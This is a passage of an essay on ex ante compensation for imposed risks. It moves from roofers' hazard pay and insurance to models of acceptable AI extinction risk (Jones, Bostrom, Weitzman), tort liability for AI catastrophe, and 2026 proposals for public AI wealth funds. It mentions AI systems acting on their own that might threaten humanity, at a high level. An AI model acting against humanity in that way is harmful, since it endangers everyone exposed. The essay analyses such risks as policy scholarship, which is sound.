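A harder problem is deciding which risks to count together. If a firm has ten roofers who each face a 1 in 2,000 risk of death per year, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that one of them will die in a given year. In a trade with 10,000 such roofers, an average of five would die each year. No single firm comes near the threshold, but the trade is well above it. Since contractualists assess general principles rather than single acts, they should presumably consider the whole trade.

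Endörfer accepts that his view has demanding implications. He suggests that perhaps officials should issue building permits only if the precautions are good enough that we wouldn't expect any construction worker to die on site. A single small site may already meet this standard, but a whole country's building industry would find it extremely difficult. He argues that the alternative lets people cause foreseeable deaths to get much less important goods for themselves.

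Endörfer allows some deadly risks when more people would be saved than killed. Suppose ambulances will kill one person if they ignore traffic rules, but two patients will die if they obey them. The strongest complaint on each side is the loss of a life, so the two complaints balance. The second patient can then object that if the ambulances have to obey the rules, her life has made no difference to the decision. Endörfer treats her complaint as a tie-breaker, so the ambulances may ignore the rules to save the two patients, but not to deliver medicine for a cold.

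Some contractualists reject tie-breakers, and this one may not help in Frick's vaccine case. If a paralysed leg is not comparable to death, there is no tie to break, and the ex post view would still favour saving about a thousand lives over preventing a million children from each having a paralysed leg. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to prefer the ex ante view or a compromise like Suikkanen's, despite what the ex ante view implies about Jeb.

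### Repair and permission

Hayenhjelm distinguishes compensation that repairs a wrong from compensation meant to justify an act beforehand. If Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, a new bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the theft. She argues that compensation can also right the wrong if it expresses real regret and an intention not to repeat it.

Nobody can express regret by paying compensation in advance. A man who pays for a bicycle he is about to steal, and plans to steal another next week, doesn't regret the theft. Hayenhjelm imagines a bully who fully compensates his victim every time, and quotes Railton's complaint that compensation then becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

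Hayenhjelm thinks an advance payment may persuade someone to accept a risk, but that it can't by itself justify the risk without the person's agreement.

She does give advance payment another purpose. Suppose everyone in a country agrees that nuclear power is worth its risks. Some people will still have to live next to the plant, and paying them more can make the arrangement fairer. She adds that the government might also have to avoid choosing the same people the next time it needs a dangerous site. Hazard pay can similarly give roofers a larger share of what everyone gains from sound roofs. That is a good reason to pay them the $3, but it doesn't make an unsafe roof acceptable.

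Some complaints about risk have little to do with money. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss janitors at Amazon's offices in San Francisco who complained in March 2020 that contractors had made them clean rooms without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had used those rooms. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that such workers have been wronged even if they never catch the virus, because someone else had unchecked power to decide how much danger they faced. The paper compares this to slavery under a kind master, who may never interfere with the slave but could at any time.

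An extra $50 a shift would not have solved that problem if the contractors could still send the janitors into infected rooms without warning. If the janitors had known about the infections and could have refused the work without losing their jobs, they would have had much less to complain about, even at their ordinary wage.

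## Whether irreversible catastrophe can be compensated

A promise to pay Jeb $500,000 for a lost arm is useful to him only if he survives the accident, the airlines have the money, and the money makes up for the arm. If he dies, no sum can compensate him, for the reason Broome gave.

The payer may also run out of money. If a company with $5 billion in assets and insurance causes $100 billion of damage, its victims get at most five cents for each dollar they lost. This problem may go away if someone richer, such as a government, agrees to pay the rest.

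Other losses have no substitute at any price. People whose island has disappeared under the sea can buy houses elsewhere, but they can't buy back the place where they grew up. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes this kind of irreversible loss from decisions that matter because they close off a choice. For example, it can be worth paying something to delay cutting down a forest, because we can't undo the cutting and may know more about the forest's value in ten years. Sunstein also points out that precautions can be irreversible, since nobody gets back the money spent on them.

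Finally, insurance fails if everyone suffers the loss together. Suppose the 1,000 people who pooled their $200 payments each lose $200,000 in a single event. The fund owes $200 million but holds only $200,000, so each member gets her own $200 back. Insurers handle earthquakes by collecting premiums in many regions, but that doesn't help with a disaster that strikes everywhere.

Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so any payment for the risk has to come in advance. A company that endangers one town can pay the residents with money from customers elsewhere. But if everyone bears the risk, redistributing money makes some people poorer and leaves them in danger. Only new wealth could compensate everybody, which is why economists usually compare the risk of extinction with economic growth.

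### The price of a chance of extinction

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives the condition for a payment that exactly compensates someone for a chance of death. He thought a society weighing the risk of its own end faced much the same decision. If *q* is the probability of death and being dead has a utility of zero, the condition is

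(1 − *q*) × *u*(after) = *u*(now)

Here *u*(now) is how good her life is at present, and *u*(after) is how good it will be with the payment if she survives. The largest risk that the payment can cover is therefore

*q* = 1 − *u*(now)/*u*(after)

To use the formula, we need to know how much a year of life is worth compared with what a person consumes in a year. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

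Whether a payment can compensate for a risk of extinction also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A common assumption is that utility is logarithmic, so a given percentage rise in consumption adds the same amount of utility at any level of wealth. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average, then utility is *u* = 6 + ln(*c*). Doubling everyone's consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.69, which justifies a 10 per cent risk of extinction. A tenfold rise justifies a 28 per cent risk. Because logarithmic utility has no upper limit, a large enough payment could in theory compensate for any risk short of certain death. For a 50 per cent risk, people would need about 400 times what they consume now.

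Many economists think that money loses its value faster than this. If *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, life today is still worth 6, but doubled consumption justifies a risk of only 8 per cent and a tenfold rise justifies 13 per cent. The payment needed for a given risk then climbs very steeply:

| Risk of extinction | Consumption needed, compared with today | Extra each year for someone on $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
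| 1% | 1.06 times | $2,600 |
| 5% | 1.46 times | $18,500 |
| 10% | 3 times | $80,000 |
| 14% | 43 times | $1.7 million |
| 15% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

For a small risk, the formula gives about the same payment as the value of a statistical life, taken here as $10 million. At a 1 per cent risk, the formula requires an extra $2,600 a year for 40 years, or about $100,000 in total, which is 1 per cent of $10 million. At a 14 per cent risk, the payment based on the value of a statistical life would be $1.4 million, but the formula requires about $67 million over the same 40 years.

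No payment can cover a risk much above 14 per cent because utility in this version is bounded. As *c* grows, 1/*c* shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches 7 but never passes it. Life at today's consumption is worth 6, and even unlimited consumption can add only 1. Someone who risks losing 6 to gain 1 can accept at most a one in seven chance of losing.

The exact limit depends on the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from disputed evidence about wages. Lee and Taylor report a usual range of $5.2 million to $13 million. The limit is 24 per cent at the low end of that range and 11 per cent at the high end.

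### Growth against survival

In a 2024 journal article, Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his first model, each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up" and that he chose them to illustrate the trade-off.

As people get richer, further growth matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the model, society should stop accepting the risk when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 per cent chance of losing everything then lowers expected welfare by as much as 10 per cent growth raises it. With logarithmic utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and society has run a one in three risk of extinction. With *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, it comes after four and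 a half years, when consumption has risen 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption. The growth would justify that risk only if a year of life were worth less than five times consumption, and it is already worth six times. The recommended period of use therefore falls from 40 years to none when the risk, which nobody knows, rises by one percentage point.

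In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at once, and people who reject the AI still get 2 per cent richer every year. This lowers the acceptable risk, since some of the AI's benefits would have come anyway. Under *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, the most risk society should accept, even for immediate unlimited consumption, falls from 14 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the AI brought growth of 10 per cent a year, the limit would be 4.9 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a separate growth model, in which society tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast the growth, if extra consumption loses value quickly enough.

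Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than riches do. Jones supposes that the AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With growth of 10 per cent, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. A person who already has plenty of money gains little from more, but an extra year of life can be as good as the one before it. Because Jones discounts later years slightly, halving the death rate makes a life worth only a third more, but that alone is enough to justify a 25 per cent risk.

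Jones admits that he leaves out spending on safety, and that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to consider what a pause might achieve. Houlden found an error in the code and corrected it in August 2025. In the new results, pausing first is best in some cases.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people now alive. He bases most of his argument on the prospect of longer lives. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because everyone alive will die of something, and about 170,000 people do every day. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

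In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises average remaining life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 42 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

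People could also delay the launch until the technology is safer, and Bostrom calculates how long they should wait. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk. According to his formula, people should wait about nine years if safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, and about four years if it halves the risk each year. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch immediately, because about 2.5 per cent of them die each year they wait.

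Bostrom then relaxes several assumptions. He allows that people may care less about years far in the future, and that an extra decade may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. He uses a mild version of the second adjustment, which would lower the 97 per cent limit to about 93 per cent. In many of his later models, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the real system to study.

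The result would change much more if life beyond about 70 added little value. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it can't show how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

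### Whose gamble it is

Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96 people in every 100, chosen at random, and to give the other four 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56, so everyone's prospects would be better before the launch. But the survivors' longer lives would not compensate the people who died.

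Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and says that this could justify lower limits than his.

Some people's prospects may get worse even when the average improves. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left to live and an 80-year-old has 10. An AI has a 30 per cent chance of killing them both, and otherwise adds 20 years to each of their lives. The older person's expected remaining life rises from 10 years to 21, while the younger person's falls from 60 to 56. The average rises, but the younger person would be right to refuse.

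The risk people would accept also depends on their income. Under *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, someone living on $20,000 a year would accept a 17 per cent risk of death to double her consumption, but someone living on $80,000 would accept less than 4 per cent. A roofing firm can hire the first person without putting the second at risk, while an AI that might kill everyone endangers both. The formula also fails for very poor people, because it implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is plainly false of the many people who live on less.

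Bostrom recognises these conflicts and says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst-off makes the best date earlier. That is one way to decide between conflicting interests, but it doesn't mean that anybody has agreed to the risk, and the young person in the example would still be worse off.

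In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom objects as someone exposed to the risk. He is 58, and writes that the race to build superintelligence affects his chances of living to 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy on their own. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by driving AI work into secret military projects.

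A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that people would quote it as a general argument for going faster, despite its disclaimers. The reply was that considering only people now alive is not the correct moral view, but may be one part of it and is worth studying separately. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that the 97 per cent figure can't be used to determine what risk would be acceptable once the other parts are included.

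### People who would never be born

The largest omission is future generations. Someone could set up a fund for the people who will live near Yucca Mountain, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have come later will never exist to receive anything. Nozick's test doesn't apply to them either, because there is nobody who could be worse off. Paying everyone alive in full would therefore still leave out most of what extinction would destroy.

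In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to cover this too but dropped the analysis because the paper was already too long.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) considers humanity's survival instead of individual people's. Delaying the launch of AGI is worthwhile as long as it reduces the launch risk by more than the risk that another disaster destroys humanity in the meantime. If that background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, we should keep waiting while each year of work cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, individuals favour launching much sooner because their own yearly risk of death is 2.5 per cent. Binder was surprised that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and worried that people who cared only about their own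 survival should accept even more.

When Jones includes future people in his calculations, the acceptable risk depends on whether the AI also lengthens lives. If it brings only riches, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as he gives the future more weight, because extinction would destroy so much of it. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. To reach the second result, he has to count longer lives for possible future people as compensation for a high chance that none of them will ever exist. People who reject that kind of trade for a single victim are unlikely to accept it for all of humanity.

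### When nobody knows the odds

McCarthy pointed out that anyone who pays in advance for a risk needs to know how large it is. Jones invented his probabilities, and Bostrom tried starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent. Averaging is one way to deal with such disagreement. If we think the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent, we should act as if it were 10.5 per cent rather than simply use the lower figure. That average is more than twice Jones's limit of 4.9 per cent.

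Weitzman argued that averaging can fail when the worst outcomes are far outside our experience. His main example was global warming. From 22 published studies and a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, he estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and his argument depended on that uncertainty. Extreme disasters are too rare for us to learn from past observations exactly how rare they are, so we have to allow for the possibility that they are more likely than they seem.

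Under the utility function *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, a disaster that cuts consumption to a hundredth is roughly ten times as bad as one that cuts it to a tenth. If each tenfold fall in consumption is 100 times less likely than the one before, the worst disasters add little to the expected loss. If each is only five times less likely, every step adds about twice as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman proved a general version of this result and named it the "dismal theorem". In such cases, a cost-benefit analysis that omits the most extreme outcomes may omit most of the expected loss.

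Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain dangers don't meet. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) examined two of these conditions: extreme outcomes have to be likely enough, and utility has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition has strange results. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is far smaller than one in a trillion. Nordhaus thought we should treat such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely so, just as economists do with a single death.

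Nordhaus also looked for evidence of the first condition. He concluded that records of the ancient climate put an upper limit on how strongly the planet warms, and that past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough to produce the theorem's result. Past collapses are weaker evidence about a new technology, though, because the disaster in question has never happened.

Weitzman had already accepted that setting a limit on how bad things can get removes the infinity, and he set one himself using a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. If that figure is 100 times yearly consumption, the calculation has to include outcomes in which people lose 99 per cent of their consumption. If it is 1,000 times, it has to include losses of 99.9 per cent. The answer is then finite, but it may depend mostly on a limit that nobody knows how to set. Weitzman (2011)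 later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical form he had given them.

The acceptable-risk formula avoids the infinity because it gives the life lost at death a finite value of 6. Nordhaus's reply therefore works for extinction as Jones models it. But Weitzman's point about ignorance still applies to payment in advance. If we don't know whether the risk is 1 per cent or 14 per cent, we don't know whether an American with average consumption is owed $2,600 a year or $1.7 million, so we can't say she has been fully compensated.

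### Charging for disasters that never reach court

If companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to be careful even if nobody could work out the right advance payment. But Weil observes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. A developer that expects to pay only for smaller accidents will therefore take too much risk.

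Weil, an American law professor, proposes that courts charge for the worst risks when survivable accidents occur. If an accident came from the same kind of danger that could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster that the developer could never pay for. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. Since only one in ten such systems would cause the smaller accident, the court would have to add $1 billion to the award for the developer to face the full expected cost in advance.

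*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary, explains that this would require major changes to American law. Courts now award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent allows them to base an award on a disaster that didn't happen. Victims also usually have to prove that the developer was careless. Weil would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care, as the law already does for some unusually dangerous activities. He would also have legislatures require more liability coverage for systems with more dangerous abilities, so that a cautious insurer could stop a reckless project by refusing to cover it.

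The payer's limited funds remain a problem. If the disaster in the example were extinction, and we valued each of eight billion lives at only $1 million, the punitive award would have to be $8 trillion. A developer that couldn't pay it would again face too small a charge. An insurer might refuse to cover any system with even a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, which some people would see as an advantage of the proposal.

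The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. Weil concedes that it wouldn't work well if developers expected few of them. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. Weil answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But if a system causes no accidents before it kills everyone, a court never has the chance to award damages.

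Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue, partly for these reasons, that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost.

Weil aims to make developers careful, not to compensate everyone they endanger. The $1 billion award would normally go to the people hurt in the smaller accident, who would receive far more than they had lost. Everyone else who had been at risk from the $1 trillion disaster would get no money, though they would be safer if the prospect of the award had made the developer more cautious.

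## Whether AI's promised benefits count as payment in advance, 2020 to 2026

A defender of AI development might say that even if the people it puts at risk get no share of Weil's punitive damages, AI already helps them and may later cure their diseases and make them richer. If those benefits count as payment for the risk, the public is in roughly the same position as the roofer.

The benefits are of three kinds. People already use AI services, such as chatbots that draft letters and write code. Developers promise much larger benefits from future systems, mainly new medicines and fast economic growth. Several companies, researchers and politicians have also proposed formal transfers of AI profits or company shares to the public.

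### Services, cures and growth

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 a month to her. Only the $30 she gains could count as payment for risk, because the other $20 is the price of the service. She gets the benefit before any catastrophe, which supports counting it as payment in advance, but she gets it because she is a customer, not because she is in danger. Her neighbour never uses the chatbot and gains nothing from it directly, yet an AI system that killed everyone would kill him too. He is in the same position as Jeb, who lives under the flight path and never flies.

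Her chatbot also runs on a model that already exists, while people who fear a catastrophe mostly fear more powerful models. If developers stopped at today's models, she could in principle keep her chatbot, so it is hard to count her $30 as payment for the next model's risks.

A developer could reply that today's services are cheap only because investors hope to profit from later ones. This may be partly true. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic appear to have struggled to make a profit while spending enormous sums on computers.

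The promised benefits are much larger. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to help produce drugs for diseases that nobody has treated successfully, as well as entirely new forms of therapy. He thinks AI could also make the economy grow extremely fast. But he writes that AI systems acting on their own could in extreme cases "threaten humanity itself".

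Amodei compares today's AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. The comparison suggests that AI, like flying, can be worth its dangers. Most people think flying is worth them partly because regulators have made it very safe, and Amodei wants a government agency with similar power to block dangerous AI models. He adds that the most powerful systems may come to resemble aeroplanes less than nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon.

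OpenAI makes a similar case in an April 2026 paper of policy ideas, which Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI promises better health, lower costs and higher living standards, but also warns that "without effective mitigation, people will be harmed". It comes close to claiming that the benefits justify the risk, but only if someone reduces the risk first. A roofing firm that relied on the $3 alone would be making a stronger claim, because it would not include that condition.

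### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for a formal transfer is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Oxford. It proposed that AI companies promise early on to give away part of any enormous profits they later made. Companies would sign voluntarily, but the promise would then be binding. The paper describes a future in which a few companies hold vast wealth although "humanity at large will have borne the risk of innovations along the way".

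The amount due would depend on a company's yearly profits as a share of world output, with rates that rise in bands like those of an income tax. A company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion from the 1 per cent band and $464 billion from the 20 per cent band, for a total of $488 billion, or $61 for each of eight billion people.

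O'Keefe and colleagues call the clause an "ex ante commitment", but it differs from ex ante compensation because the company promises the money in advance and pays it only if AI makes the company rich. In a longer report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) explain that a company would have major obligations only if it earned a windfall, which they thought unlikely.

That unlikelihood helps make the clause legal. Directors must act in their company's interest, and American courts judge a donation by its expected cost when the directors agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the promise's expected cost in 2019 would have been about $649 million, not much more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

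But the promise is also worth little to the public, about eight cents for each person alive on the same assumptions. At $10 million per statistical life, eight cents would pay for a 1 in 125 million chance of death. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the clause to help people who lost their jobs and to limit inequality, so the small sum is not a defect in their plan. It would, however, weaken any argument that the clause had paid people for a risk of extinction. No major developer appears to have signed it.

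### Funds and dividends in 2026

By 2026 the discussion had moved from profits to shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay them the returns directly. The paper left open where the fund's money would come from. Gardels notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested taxing large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. OpenAI's paper describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", so they don't oblige OpenAI to pay anyone.

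The largest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 to create a sovereign wealth fund by taking half the stock of America's biggest AI companies through a one-time tax. His Senate office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill would bind the companies only if Congress passed it.

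In June, President Trump told reporters that he would meet AI executives to discuss giving something back, and that "the public will become very rich" (Fortune, 2026). The next month, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported talks about a much smaller transfer, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. By November the company was worth $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026). At that valuation, the stake is worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, it would have been worth about $125 each.

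Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme, rather than to the public at large. Together these come to about a dollar per American. Anthropic would turn to basic income or public wealth funds only if AI caused unprecedented unemployment. At lower levels of unemployment, it favours measures such as retraining and better unemployment insurance. Unemployment insurance is ex post compensation, because it pays people who have already lost their jobs.

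Most of these proposals also have a purpose other than paying for danger. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the proceeds. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly treats profit-sharing as compensation for the human work and creativity that AI systems learn from. If companies owe people for their work, a dividend can settle that debt, but the same dollars can't also pay for a risk, just as a roofer's back wages aren't hazard pay.

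### Seven questions about the offer

The roofer's $3 is a useful standard for all this, at least if she understands the danger and has another job to go to. AI's benefits compare as follows:

| Question | Services people use now | Promised cures and growth | Proposed transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it paid before the harm? | Yes | Mostly not | Only if a government acts soon |
| Is it certain? | Yes, for present users | No | No |
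| Does it reach the people exposed? | Only some of them | Perhaps all who survive | Mostly people in one country |
| Is it sized to the risk? | No | No | No |
| Did people accept it in return for the risk? | No | No | No |
| Could they refuse the risk? | No | No | Partly, under Sanders's bill |
| Do they keep it if things go wrong? | They keep what they have already had | No | They keep cash, but shares may become worthless |

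Unless drug approval becomes much faster, people would face the most dangerous AI systems years before they got most of the promised medicines. Amodei thinks AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if current trends last another year or two. He also says that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, a process he wants to speed up.

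All of the transfers are also too small to compensate people for a substantial risk. On the assumptions that gave a limit of about 14 per cent in Jones's model, $1,000 a year for life would compensate an average American for a 0.4 per cent risk of extinction. The proposals also do not adjust the payment to the danger. A dividend on shares rises when companies make more money, whether their systems have become safer or more dangerous.

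Sanders's bill does more to let the public refuse the risk. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block company decisions that hurt Americans. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. This part of the bill would do more about the risk than the dividend would, though it has nothing to do with paying people. A government that held shares but had no duty to block harmful decisions might do less, since it would profit when the companies it regulates profit.

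### What people keep if it goes wrong

Suppose the roofing firm stops paying the extra $3 an hour and instead promises each roofer $6,000 at the end of the year, the same amount for 2,000 hours, provided she is alive to collect it. A roofer who falls to her death after three months would have received $1,500 under the old arrangement, which she could have enjoyed or spent on life insurance for her children. Under the new one, she has faced the same danger and received nothing for it.

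Cures and growth that arrive only if humanity avoids catastrophe are, like the $6,000, the prize in a gamble rather than ex ante compensation, because people who die in the catastrophe would never receive them.

An economist might give this distinction little weight. If a roofer's yearly chance of death is 1 in 2,000, a year-end bonus paid only if the roofer survives is worth, at the start of the year, just a few dollars less than the same amount paid hourly. Jones's and Bostrom's calculations likewise count the benefits only in outcomes where people survive, and a large enough benefit can still improve someone's prospects. This reasoning is correct, but the form of the payment matters for other reasons.

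Many catastrophes would leave survivors. If someone used AI to create a disease that killed a million people in 2029, and AI-designed drugs cured several cancers in 2035, only the survivors would get the drugs. The million people who died would have faced the same risk without benefiting from the drugs, and it would be strange to tell their families that the cures had paid the victims for it.

The promised benefits also do little to make developers careful. Hazard pay can give a firm a reason to install a guard rail, but a developer that promises cures promises the same ones whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Its owners have some reason for caution, because they would lose their own lives and fortunes in the worst outcomes, but they don't have to pay more as the danger to everyone else grows.

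Some of the prize may become payment over time. A catastrophe can't take back five good years that an AI-designed drug has already given a patient, or a dividend that people have already spent. Future dividends are less secure, because share values can fall quickly. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the government's holding in the chip maker Intel fell from as much as $61 billion to about $41 billion after a sell-off lasting a few weeks. An AI company that caused a disaster would probably lose far more of its value, just when its victims most needed the money.

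Sanders's office says that if AI companies' value fell, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. Taxpayers would indeed owe nothing, but people who relied on the $1,000 would get less, or nothing if the companies collapsed.

### Why the gamble might still be fair

The best reply is that people can have good reason to take a gamble that benefits them only if they win. The patient in Bostrom's comparison gets a longer life only if she survives the surgery, and nobody thinks the surgeon should pay her first. If AI improved everyone's prospects, each person could want it to go ahead even though a catastrophe would leave her with nothing.

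This argument seems right, but it shows only that the lack of advance payment doesn't by itself make AI development wrong. It depends on the gamble having good odds, so anyone who relies on it has to give up the separate claim that the public has already been paid. The odds also have to be good for each person, not just on average.

The odds also have to be better than those of going more slowly. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and successful AI would give her another 20. If developers launch it now with a 10 per cent chance of killing her at once, she can expect 54 more years. If waiting five years cuts the risk to 2 per cent, she can expect about 59, provided nothing else kills her in the meantime. Launching now is better for her than never having AI, but worse than waiting. Someone who would die within five years without AI might reasonably prefer to launch now.

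The surgical patient can choose her surgeon and can say no. In 2023, before the recent proposals for public funds, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, described how a single group could decide to take a risk for everybody. Their example is a team that wants to release an AI system with biological skills, which could speed up medical research but might also help someone build a weapon. One team that "thinks the benefits outweigh the risks" can release the system even if most others disagree, and nobody can reverse the release afterwards.

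The problem gets worse as the number of teams grows. If ten teams each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a release is worth the risk, and they judge independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. In Thaler and Rosen's labour market, the people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs and bear the risk themselves, whereas the AI team that minds danger least exposes everyone. A regulator that could block a release, as Amodei proposes, would prevent one team from deciding alone, at least within the regulator's country.

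### Laboratory staff and everyone else

People who work for AI developers seem much closer to the roofer. They keep their salaries whatever happens, they usually know more about the technology than the public does, and they can resign. Many also hold shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have promised most of their wealth to philanthropy and that staff have pledged shares too. These gifts may do a lot of good, but they are voluntary, and the donors don't owe them to anyone for bearing a risk.

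Yet resigning does not protect a researcher from extinction the way quitting protects a roofer from falling off a roof. A researcher who leaves for a job at a bank faces the same chance of extinction as before, unless her leaving changes what the laboratory does.

The labour market cannot price the risk of extinction, because a wage premium depends on one job being more dangerous than another. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent a year for both laboratory staff and bank clerks, a laboratory doesn't have to pay extra to recruit someone who dreads it. Its researchers may earn very high salaries because their skills are scarce, but those salaries don't include a premium for extinction risk unless some researchers have demanded one for reasons of conscience.

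Staff are still much better placed than outsiders in other ways, because they have some influence over how their employer tests and releases its systems and share directly in its success. An outside organisation may have neither advantage. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, revealed serious cybersecurity risks that could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. A small water company that has never bought an AI service may now have to spend more on protecting its computers, without being paid for the new risk.

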